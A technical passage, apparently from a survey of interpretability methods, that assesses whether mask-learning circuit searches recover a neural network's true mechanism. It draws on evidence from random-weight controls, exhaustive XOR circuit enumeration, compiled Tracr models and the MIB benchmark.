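For 2^2,620 candidates and 200 prompts, the bound is 2.1. Accuracy can't be off by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 100,000 prompts it falls to 0.095. This is one reason to prefer a search that can handle large datasets, as Edge Pruning can. But the guarantee only covers prompts of the same kind, so the search could still select a shortcut that fits the templates.

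### Why this is only an upper bound

A mask with 2,600 bits can store at most 2,600 arbitrary yes/no answers, and it may store far fewer, because many masks give the same output and others give no useful output. The Edge Pruning results from Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the real capacity is much lower than the bit count. A mask for one of their indirect object circuits carries about 7,000 bits, yet the circuits found with 200 prompts were almost as faithful on unseen sentences as those found with 100,000. If the search had memorized the 200 prompts, its circuits would have done far worse on those sentences.

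The subset-sum construction also relies on building a new weight by choosing which raw numbers to add, which an edge mask can't do. An edge mask leaves the weights alone and only chooses between two signals that the network itself computed, so the search can rewire the model's existing parts but can't create new ones. Those signals are still summed, but they are vectors of 768 numbers, and the receiving component applies its own trained function to the sum.

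A theorem by Malach and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Masks that remove whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer are about as powerful as training only the output weights and leaving the hidden neurons random. Earlier work had shown that such training can't efficiently approximate even one ReLU neuron. Masks on single weights can, so coarser masks are strictly weaker, at least in that setting. A head or an edge in GPT-2 small is much coarser than a weight.

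Rewiring is enough for some imitations, though. A trained language model has many useful parts, including heads that copy names, and the shortcut that copies the first name in the sentence may need only a few of them. Random networks have no such parts, so theorems about them could understate the risk of finding an imitation as well as overstate it.

The theorems apply most closely to masks on single weights, which both DiscoGP and the original form of subnetwork probing use. The theorems cover fully connected ReLU networks with independent random weights, and GPT-2 small is not such a network. But if the ratio of 21 random weights for each target weight held, GPT-2 small's 124.5 million weights could contain an arbitrary network of about six million weights, around 15 times the size of the digit recognizer. When masks act on single weights, a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that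 the search found the model's mechanism, unless something else limits the search.

### Every circuit in a network that computes XOR

Counting arguments can't determine how many of the possible masks imitate a trained network, but in a very small network one can test every mask. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and called a circuit perfect if it got every validation example right.

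Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. A network like theirs has roughly 10,600 circuits if one counts only connections that lie on a path from an input to the output, so fewer than 1% were perfect. The number 85 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because it includes the full network, which contains all the others, and counts a circuit with one superfluous connection separately. They deleted everything outside each circuit, which amounts to zero ablation, so another ablation might have given a different number.

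They then asked what each circuit computes. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations on all the inputs. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

A second XOR network, which the paper describes in more detail, shows why there are so many interpretations. It had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and the paper lists all 24 for one of the circuits. One neuron in the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. To read the neuron as a logic gate, one has to split these three levels into two groups. The activations are equally consistent with "not both", which groups the middle level with the highest, and "neither", which groups it with the lowest.

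Other interpretations differ less than the count suggests. The gates assigned to the output neuron often differ only on combinations of inputs that it never receives. Ignoring that neuron's label reduces the 24 interpretations to 10. Some of those 10 could reasonably be called different descriptions of a single computation, but even a few real alternatives are a problem for anyone who wants to identify the mechanism.

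### Stricter criteria and larger networks

Faithfulness only compares outputs, so Méloux and colleagues also tried a criterion that tests activations inside the intact network. The researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and specifies which neurons store each intermediate value. Suppose one neuron is supposed to store "A or B". The researcher records that neuron's activation on the input (0, 0) and inserts it while the network processes (0, 1). Under the algorithm, the output should change from 1 to 0. The proposal passes if the network and the algorithm agree for every intermediate value and every pair of inputs.

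This test is much harder to pass than faithfulness, but it still did not single out one explanation. In the first network, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different assignments of neurons to intermediate values. In the second network, they tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed.

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation, and they ask why one should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. The sparsity penalty in mask learning dismisses explanations for this reason. The penalty is a sensible way to keep circuits readable, but the network need not use the smallest circuit that is sufficient for the task.

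When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. The median number of assignments that passed the stricter test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute up to six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, but it never fell to one, and the change beyond four gates was not statistically significant. This is the best reason in the paper to hope that language models are less ambiguous, since they have to fit a huge number of tasks into the same weights and so have less spare capacity for each one.

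The test closest to a realistic network used images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. The network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three, and Méloux and colleagues enumerated circuits only in the small final part. They found 3,209 that worked. Each, joined to the whole first part, is a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209. The ambiguity therefore persists with real data and a larger network, though they counted circuits among only a few neurons. They accept that language models may behave differently, but they think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

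### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation must be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets someone predict the model's behaviour or change it reliably, and more than one explanation can do so. They illustrate this with a dispute over a related method, which looks for directions in a network's activations that store a given value. Makelov and colleagues had warned in 2023 that intervening on such a direction can switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides wanted different things from an explanation.

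For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards. An explanation could be required to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. It could also be tested against several criteria instead of optimized for one. They doubt that a single explanation is always achievable, and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

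The comparison with mechanics holds only for circuits that agree on every input anyone might test. Circuits {A} and {C} in the three-component example were equally faithful on the search prompts but disagreed on other inputs. Even on the pragmatic view, a researcher who has found one of many faithful circuits needs to know whether the others would make the same predictions outside the search set.

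## Experiments on networks with random weights

Three papers from 2019 and 2020 showed that gradient descent on a mask can usually find the kind of subnetwork that Malach and colleagues proved exists. The three papers were about understanding training and storing many skills in one network, but researchers who use masks to interpret models have run the same kind of search as a control. If a mask search scores well on a network that has learned nothing, a high score on a trained network is weak evidence about what that network has learned.

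### Supermasks

To find their lottery tickets, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the weights that ended up smallest, returned the others to their starting values and trained again. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) investigated why this worked, and in one experiment they skipped the second round of training. They applied the mask, which specifies the weights to keep, to a network with random weights and tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An untrained network gets about 10% of the digits right, but with the mask it got nearly 40%. They called such masks supermasks.

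A better rule keeps the weights that are large at the end of training and still have the sign they started with. This gave about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When Zhou and colleagues also replaced every random weight with a constant of the same sign, the best results rose to 86% and 41%. They argue that these rules tend to remove weights that training was already pushing towards zero. Setting such a weight to zero moves it the rest of the way, so the mask reproduces part of the effect of training.

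These masks still came from a full training run. Zhou and colleagues then optimized the mask directly, without training the weights. As in most mask learning, each step draws a new mask at random, and gradient descent uses the correct labels to adjust each weight's probability of being kept. The best version also scales up the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. The table shows accuracy on test images, in percent.

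| Network | Weights | Mask from a simple rule | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 266,000 | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 2.4 million | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

On MNIST, choosing which random weights to keep worked as well as training them, in ordinary networks far narrower than the theorem from Malach and colleagues requires. Most of the difference in width is probably because the theorem's subnetwork has to reproduce a particular target network, while the search can use any subnetwork that does the task.

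The MNIST mask has 266,000 entries, and the labels of the 55,000 training images contain about 183,000 bits, so the mask could in principle have stored every label. The test accuracy shows that the search found something more general. On both CIFAR-10 networks in the table, however, Zhou and colleagues saw significant overfitting and had to stop the search early.

### Edge-popup

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random draws were holding these results back. A network has so many subnetworks that the search will almost never draw the same one twice, which makes the gradients noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, makes no random draws. The edges in its name are single weights, not the connections between heads and MLPs that circuit searches mask. It works like this:

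1. Every weight gets a positive score and keeps its random value throughout.
2. To run the network, the algorithm keeps the k% of weights in each layer with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. It computes the loss and, for each neuron, how the loss would change if the neuron's input were slightly larger.
4. It updates the score of every weight, including those currently set to zero.

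The update is

new score = s − α · g · Z · w

where s is the old score, α is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving neuron's input, Z is the output of the sending neuron and w is the fixed weight. A weight's score goes up if its contribution would move the neuron's input in the direction that reduces the loss.

This update uses an approximate gradient. A weight is either in the top k% or not, so a tiny change in its score usually doesn't affect which weights are kept, and the true gradient is zero. In the backward pass only, the algorithm therefore treats the keep-or-drop step as if it passed the score through unchanged, a method called a straight-through estimator.

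Suppose a neuron can keep only one of two incoming weights, P and Q, and g is −0.5, so a larger input would reduce the loss. P is off, has a score of 0.50 and would contribute 0.6 to the input. Q is on, has a score of 0.52 and contributes −0.4. With α = 0.1, P's score rises to 0.53 and Q's falls to 0.50, so P replaces Q. The neuron's input rises from −0.4 to 0.6, and the loss falls by roughly 0.5. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap like this always reduces the loss on the current batch of images if the loss is smooth enough.

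On CIFAR-10, the best subnetworks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues note that the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half of the weights are kept. They also widened the random network while keeping the number of weights in the subnetwork constant, and accuracy went up because there were more subnetworks to choose from. A larger search space is therefore enough by itself to make a mask search better at producing a subnetwork that does the task.

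On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, edge-popup kept 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50, a widened version of a standard image network. The selected subnetwork classified 73.3% of the validation images correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which has fewer weights to choose from, the selected subnetwork reached 68.6%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. These results used weights of constant size and random sign. With normally distributed weights, the Wide ResNet-50 reached only 68.0%.

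The search never used the validation images, so these subnetworks pass a held-out test with images of the same kind.

### One random network for 2,500 tasks

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new tasks. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by keeping the weights of one random network fixed and searching for a separate mask for each task.

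In the largest experiment, each task was MNIST with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After 2,500 of these tasks, the network's average accuracy was 93.45%, compared with 94.71% when a separate network was trained for each task. The 93.45% was measured in a harder setting, where the system had to identify which of the 2,500 tasks an image came from, using only that image. To do this, the system ran the network with an equal blend of all the masks, computed which mask would most reduce the output's uncertainty if given slightly more weight, and then used that mask alone.

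Masks on a random network also worked on harder images when the system was told which task it faced. With ImageNet split into 100 tasks of ten classes each, masks on a random ResNet-50 averaged 89.58%, and separately trained networks averaged 92.55%. Wortsman and colleagues also split a 100-class version of CIFAR into 20 tasks of five classes and measured how much the random network contributes without a mask. Training only a new final layer for each task gave 50.00% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. Masks gave 89.57%, so the choice of mask accounted for more than half of the gain over guessing.

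If sufficiency were the only test, we would conclude from these 2,500 subnetworks that the network contains a circuit for each task. In a sense it does, but almost everything specific to a task is in the mask, which the search produced.

### BERT with its weights reset

Cao and colleagues ran the control to evaluate subnetwork search as an interpretation method. They searched for subnetworks in three versions of BERT: the pretrained model, a model with a random encoder and the original word embeddings, and a model with all weights random. A good method should score high on the pretrained model and low on the other two. They masked neurons, using roughly 55,000 mask entries, and again trained the small classifier with the mask. They compared this method with the small neural network on BERT's output and with full training of BERT's weights.

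The tasks were labelling parts of speech, dependency parsing (finding which word each word depends on, and how) and named entity recognition (marking names of people, places and organizations). The scores are percentages, but each task has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a task.

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
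| | Small network | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| | Training all weights | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | Small network | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| | Training all weights | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Named entities | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | Small network | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| | Training all weights | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

BERT with a random encoder still labels the part of speech of 87.53% of words correctly because its embeddings are intact. An embedding is the vector BERT assigns to a word, or part of a word, before the encoder mixes in information from the rest of the sentence. Cao and colleagues expected this version to do well on tasks that depend mainly on the word itself, as part-of-speech labeling does. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner. Words that behave alike also tend to have similar embeddings, so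 the classifier can often guess correctly for a word it has rarely seen. The embeddings survive the random encoder because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

When the embeddings are random as well, accuracy falls to 71.53%. Each word still has its own vector, so the classifier can presumably memorize the labels of common words, but similar words no longer have similar vectors. Parsing depends on the other words in the sentence, which a word's embedding doesn't encode. Resetting the encoder lowers the parsing score by 32.55 points, compared with only 5.86 for part-of-speech tagging.

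This control shows that most of the 93.39% score on parts of speech can be reached without a trained encoder, so the score is not strong evidence that BERT's encoder works them out. The parsing result is much better evidence that pretraining put something useful in the encoder.

Cao and colleagues also say that their mask search is less able than the small network to learn a task on its own, but their results support this less clearly than their summary suggests. On the two reset models, the mask and the small network score within about three points of each other in five of six comparisons, and the mask scores slightly higher on parts of speech. The exception is named entities with everything reset, where the mask gets 30.83 and the small network 53.25. A better argument for the mask is that it scores higher than the small network on the pretrained model, so the gap between the pretrained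 model and the one with a reset encoder is wider for the mask on all three tasks. On parsing, the gap is 32.55 points for the mask and 22.56 for the small network.

A stronger sparsity penalty leaves the search less of the network to work with, which can help separate a trained network from a random one, but not on every task, and too strong a penalty reverses the result. On named entities, raising the penalty 25-fold cut the score of the fully reset model from 30.83 to 3.41, while the pretrained model fell from 87.94 to 72.26. On parsing, the fully reset model stayed between about 40 and 43 at every setting. With the strongest penalty, 125 times the original, the pretrained model did worse than the one with a random encoder on both parts of speech and named entities, because the very sparse mask had cut away much of what the pretrained encoder contributes, while the random encoder contributed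 little to begin with.

Cao and colleagues also compared where the subnetworks were located. In the pretrained model, the remaining weights for each task were concentrated in particular layers, with part-of-speech tagging earliest, then parsing, then named entity recognition. Earlier work that trained a classifier on each layer had found the same order. In the model with a random encoder, the remaining weights were spread evenly over the layers. This is useful evidence for mask learning because the loss doesn't reward putting a subnetwork in any particular layer.

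### Random networks in *Break It Down*

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used masks to test whether networks split a task into parts. In one task, the network sees four images, each with two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside the other and touching it. A network could solve this with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a single template for the combination.

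After training a network on the full task, they froze its weights and searched for a mask over individual weights that leaves a subnetwork handling only one part of the task, such as "inside". They trained the mask on correct labels for that part, with a penalty for keeping weights. If the network has separate detectors, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on images that test "inside" than on those that test "touching", and removing it from the full network should damage "inside" more than "touching". Most of the trained networks, both image networks and a small version of BERT, showed this pattern to some degree.

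Lepori and colleagues then repeated the search on networks with random weights. The isolated subnetworks again handled the part they were optimized for and not the other, so this test doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Removing the subnetwork did distinguish them. In a random ResNet-50, performance fell to chance on everything. In a random BERT, the remaining network often did well on the part it was supposed to have lost and badly on the other, the reverse of what separate detectors would produce. They conclude that their main results reflect the internal mechanisms of the trained networks and are not by-products of mask training.

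The ablation is a better test than running the subnetwork in isolation because it depends on what the rest of the network does, while the isolated subnetwork only has to do what the search optimized for. A random ResNet-50 has no "touching" detector to leave intact, and no mask for "inside" is likely to leave one behind by accident.

However, three of the six patterns for ResNet-50 did not differ significantly from those in random networks. These were the patterns for both parts of the inside-and-touching task, and for counting shapes in a task that combined counting with touching. They were also the three for which removing the subnetwork from the trained ResNet-50 had no significant selective effect. Each task had at most three trained networks, so the experiment may have been too small to detect real effects in some of these cases.

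The comparison also favours the trained networks. For each one, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings of the mask search and, among those whose subnetwork reached 90% accuracy, kept the one with the largest ablation effect in the expected direction. They then reused these settings for the random networks, so only the trained networks got up to 24 attempts at showing the pattern. A stricter control would repeat the whole selection on each random network. This might not change the conclusion, since the random networks' ablation results looked qualitatively different, but it would make the significance tests easier to trust.

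### What carries over to circuit search

The supermask results show what an unconstrained mask search can achieve. In the ImageNet experiment, specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, nearly five times as many as writing down the labels of all the training images. The search also used correct labels and kept a large share of the weights. Circuit searches in language models usually differ on all three points. The circuit that Conmy and colleagues found for completing a date with a later year keeps 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges and takes about 700 bits to specify.

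Cao and colleagues' results for a fully reset BERT suggest that this difference matters. The table compares scores from masking random weights with scores from training the same network from a random start. The BERT masks in the table were trained with the weakest sparsity penalty, and stronger penalties raised the parsing score to no more than 43.4.

| Task | Units masked | Mask on random weights | Trained weights |
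|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, Zhou and colleagues | 266,000 weights | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues | 69 million weights | 73.3 | 78.1 |
| Parts of speech, Cao and colleagues | about 55,000 neurons | 71.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependency parsing, Cao and colleagues | about 55,000 neurons | 39.8 | 74.5 |
| Named entities, Cao and colleagues | about 55,000 neurons | 30.8 | 70.1 |

Masks on single weights perform almost as well as full training. Masks on neurons perform much worse, even with a trained classifier, which agrees with the theorem that masks on whole neurons are weaker. Granularity may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks and networks also differ, and Cao and colleagues used a sparsity penalty while the supermask searches did not. Still, a high score from a weight mask deserves much more suspicion than one from a neuron mask. An edge mask with a few thousand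 bits should be safer still, at least against imitations built from random weights, but this is an extrapolation, because all five experiments masked weights or neurons, not the edges between heads and MLPs.

The same control takes some care on an edge search, because most of these searches minimize the KL divergence from the full model. The output of a random GPT-2 small has nothing to do with the task, and changing "John" to "Sally" in the prompt would probably barely affect it, so even an empty circuit would look faithful. Normalized faithfulness is no better, since it divides by the difference between the full and the empty network, which would be close to zero. A meaningful control would have to score circuits in the random network against the correct answers or the trained model's output. The score on random networks can then serve as a baseline for a statistical test.

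Even a well-designed control of this kind misses one form of imitation, a subnetwork built from useful parts of the trained network. Cao and colleagues cite 2018 work by Mallya and colleagues, who adapted a network trained on ImageNet to new tasks by learning a mask over its weights. The resulting subnetworks depend on what the network learned, so a random network could well score much lower. But they can't be the network's mechanism for tasks it had never done. In the three-component example, {C} is this kind of imitation. Resetting the weights would destroy C along with A, so the circuit would score badly in the random network and pass the control, but it would still fail on the new prompts.

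## Experiments with a known or published reference circuit

Comparing a search's result with a reference circuit can expose an imitation built from useful parts of the trained network, which resetting the network's weights can't do. In some small networks, researchers know the mechanism because they put it there. For ordinary language models, the best reference is a published, hand-traced circuit, which may leave out parts of the mechanism.

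### Recovering compiled programs

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, without any training. Each step of the program runs in a particular head or MLP, so anyone who has the program can work out which edges the network uses.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on two compiled networks. One has two layers and outputs, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The other has three layers and reverses a list. In both networks, Edge Pruning found every edge of the true circuit and no others.

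This is better evidence for mask learning than a faithfulness score because it checks the edges themselves. But the test is easy, because a compiled model should have few parts that its program doesn't need, which leaves a search little material for building an imitation. A search has more material in GPT-2 small, which has parts for everything it learned in training.

The search also needed tuning. For the first program, 720 steps were enough. For the second, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to make the sparsity pressure too weak or too strong, and they fixed this by running 6,000 steps with a more aggressive target. Researchers can tune the search this way on a compiled network because they can tell whether the resulting circuit is too large or too small. They can't do so on GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the right size for a circuit.

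They also compared Edge Pruning's circuits in GPT-2 small with published ones, counting a component as included if the circuit kept at least one of its edges. Edge Pruning matched the published circuit slightly better than ACDC did on identifying indirect objects, and slightly worse on completing a date with a later year. Bhaskar and colleagues prefer to judge circuits by faithfulness rather than by this kind of overlap, since researchers who trace circuits by hand usually ablate one component at a time and can miss interactions. This objection is fair, but it also makes a match with the published circuit weaker evidence that a search worked.

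### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared many more methods in the circuit track of MIB, which has four tasks: indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It covers GPT-2 small and three newer models, up to Llama-3.1 8B. Each task has prompts for searching, prompts for tuning, a public test set and a private one. Researchers upload their circuits, and a server scores them on the private set. For indirect objects, the private sentences use names and objects absent from the public training and test sets, so a circuit that only worked for particular names would lose points, but the new names don't expose a shortcut based on sentence structure.

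The two faithfulness measures, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD), are computed from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and CMD is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness. Large circuits get most of the weight in both, because half of the size range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 2% and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would be only 0.034, where 0 is perfect and randomly chosen edges get about 0.7. The circuits that researchers try to interpret are often smaller than 2%, such as the 385-edge circuit from Li and Janson, which has about 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges.

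Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They took the idea from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues built around known circuits in 2024. Each search method scores every edge by importance, so they could check whether the edges of the true circuit scored highest. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

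Mueller and colleagues learned masks with Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling. The table compares it with methods that score one edge at a time. The first three numeric columns give the CMD, where lower is better, and the last gives the AUROC.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
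| Ablating each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP, signals from altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average signals | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

On indirect objects, mask learning did about as well as the best methods. In the one network whose true circuit is known, its AUROC of 0.74 was also similar to theirs, so optimizing the output did not lead it to noticeably worse edges there. But 0.74 is far from recovering the circuit. If the true circuit had 10 of a network's 1,000 edges, the average true edge would rank below about 257 wrong ones. The AUROC figures are also noisy enough that a difference of a few hundredths between two methods means little, since random scores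 got 0.44 here instead of the expected 0.50.

On the multiple-choice task, mask learning did worse than the EAP methods that use altered prompts, with a distance of 0.20 against 0.05 to 0.08. The task has only 110 search prompts, so a mask with an entry for every edge might have overfit them. The search might also have stopped at a poor solution. The distance on the search prompts would distinguish these explanations, because overfitting would make it much lower than 0.20.

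### What the rankings reward

The two rows for EAP show how much a faithfulness ranking depends on the ablation. On GPT-2 small, EAP's distance was 0.03 when it used signals from altered prompts and 0.29 when it used average signals. MIB scores every circuit with signals from altered prompts, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected circuits found with the same ablation to do better. The advantage disappears on the known circuit, where average signals gave a slightly higher AUROC. Part of the apparent improvement in the circuit therefore comes from using the same ablation in the search and the test.

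The most extreme case is the method that ablates each edge separately and measures the exact effect. It had the best distance on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but the worst AUROC, 0.28, which was measured on a different model. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the method tended to rank the true edges below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results are uneven because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts, and because it ignores what happens when several edges are missing together. Since the two scores come from different models, the low AUROC doesn't prove that the circuit in GPT-2 small is wrong, but a good distance in one model doesn't guarantee that the same method will find the right edges in another.

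Mueller and colleagues find it unsurprising that uniform gradient sampling did less well on the CPR, because it "directly optimizes for maintaining model behavior" instead of looking only for components that improve the answer. This favours a mask learner that minimizes KL divergence, since it doesn't seek circuits that outperform the model. It also means that the CMD is close to the mask learner's training objective, so its low distances partly reflect how well the optimizer works. Mueller and colleagues add that one might have expected a method that considers many edges at once to win, but it did not.

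*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition built on MIB, to which researchers submitted eight new methods. Mondorf and colleagues started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores and reached a distance of 0.07 on the multiple-choice task, well below the 0.20 of uniform gradient sampling. Averaging these Edge Pruning results with three EAP variants gave 0.04, slightly better than any single method in the table above. Mask learning thus does well here when it has a good starting point.

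The same combination had the highest CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, 2.43. A perfect copy of the model would score 1. These circuits favoured the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the model does, so they can't be an accurate description of what it computes. Circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must also have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the table in Arad and colleagues gives the same method a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, one chosen to perform well and the other to resemble the model. Arad and colleagues give no AUROC for any submission, so we can't tell from the competition whether better faithfulness also brought better recovery of a known circuit.

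### Comparing circuits of equal size

All these rankings assume that a more faithful circuit is better. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing two circuits of the same size to see whether the one with the better faithfulness score also behaves more like the model on new prompts.

The experiments use four tasks with published circuits: identifying indirect objects, predicting a later year, completing the documentation of a Python function, and producing the letters of an acronym. The Python task uses a small transformer without MLPs, and the other three use GPT-2 small, which is larger. The experiments also include ten InterpBench networks with known circuits. For each task, 100 prompts were set aside for validation and 100 for testing.

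The faithfulness score is the KL divergence from the full model on the validation prompts. They compare it with agreement, the percentage of the circuit's answers on the test prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. For the year task, they instead count any later year as correct. When measuring agreement, they always replace the signals outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, using three different substitute prompts per test prompt. They call it a misranking when the circuit with the better KL score has the lower agreement.

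KL divergence and answer agreement can disagree harmlessly when the model is close to a tie. Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 0.55 and John 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but answers John. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.69 but still answers Mary. KL ranks the first circuit higher and agreement ranks the second higher, and KL's ranking is more reasonable on this prompt. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes near a tie can flip an answer. They ask whether choosing circuits by KL loses much agreement in practice, so the size of the loss matters as much as how often the rankings differ.

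### Misranking without any search

Geng and colleagues first tested faithfulness on circuits that no search had optimized, so that any failure could not be attributed to the optimizer. They removed randomly chosen components from each reference circuit and added the same number from outside it. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level.

As one would hope, agreement fell as more edges were replaced. The published circuit for indirect objects agreed with the model on 99.0% of answers. Replacing 5% of its edges lowered the average to 94.7%, replacing 20% lowered it to 66.2%, and replacing 75% to 47.7%, about what guessing between two names would give.

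When the substitute signals came from other prompts, KL misranked some pairs of edited circuits in all 14 tasks. It misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four tasks with published circuits and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench networks. No search had selected these circuits for a high score, so an optimizer exploiting the score can't explain the misranking, and the objective is also at fault.

But most of these errors were small. On the four tasks with published circuits, KL misranked 2,879 of 50,535 pairs, and the median loss was one percentage point of agreement. The loss was five points or more in only 333 pairs (0.7% of the total). Nearly identical circuits are also the hardest to rank. On the indirect-object task, KL misranked 26% of pairs in which both circuits differed from the published one by a single edge, but only 8% of pairs in which each had lost half of its edges.

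Geng and colleagues also tried zero ablation, replacing signals from outside the circuit with zeros when computing the KL score but leaving the agreement measure unchanged. The misranking rate on the year task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. Across the four tasks, 21% of pairs were misranked with a loss of at least five points in agreement. In one InterpBench network, the edited circuits got a better KL score than the known circuit in most comparisons, although their agreement with the model was much lower, by an average of 61 points in those misrankings.

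### Circuits from four search methods

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a mask learner that applies subnetwork probing to edges. They ran each method 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, with a different random seed each time, which produced 1,680 circuits. Every circuit was the same size as the reference for its task. For the four tasks with published circuits, the table gives the share of pairs of circuits from the same method that KL misranked, with the average loss of agreement for the misranked pairs in brackets.

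| Method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP (mask learning) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With signals from other prompts, the mask learner had the lowest misranking rate of the four. If directly optimizing the score were the main cause of misranking, one would expect its rate to be the highest. KL misranked circuits from EAP and EAP-IG more often, though neither method optimizes the score directly.

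Without the acronym task, the difference between the mask learner and EAP nearly disappears, with rates of 15.6% and 16.0%. The mask learner returned 30 different circuits on that task and EAP only six, so the task makes up a quarter of the mask learner's pairs and almost none of EAP's. EAP-IG and ACDC still have higher rates without it, at 24.5% and 20.4%.

A low misranking rate also doesn't mean that a method finds good circuits. The next table gives the average agreement of each method's circuits, in percent.

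| Task | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Later year | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Python documentation | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
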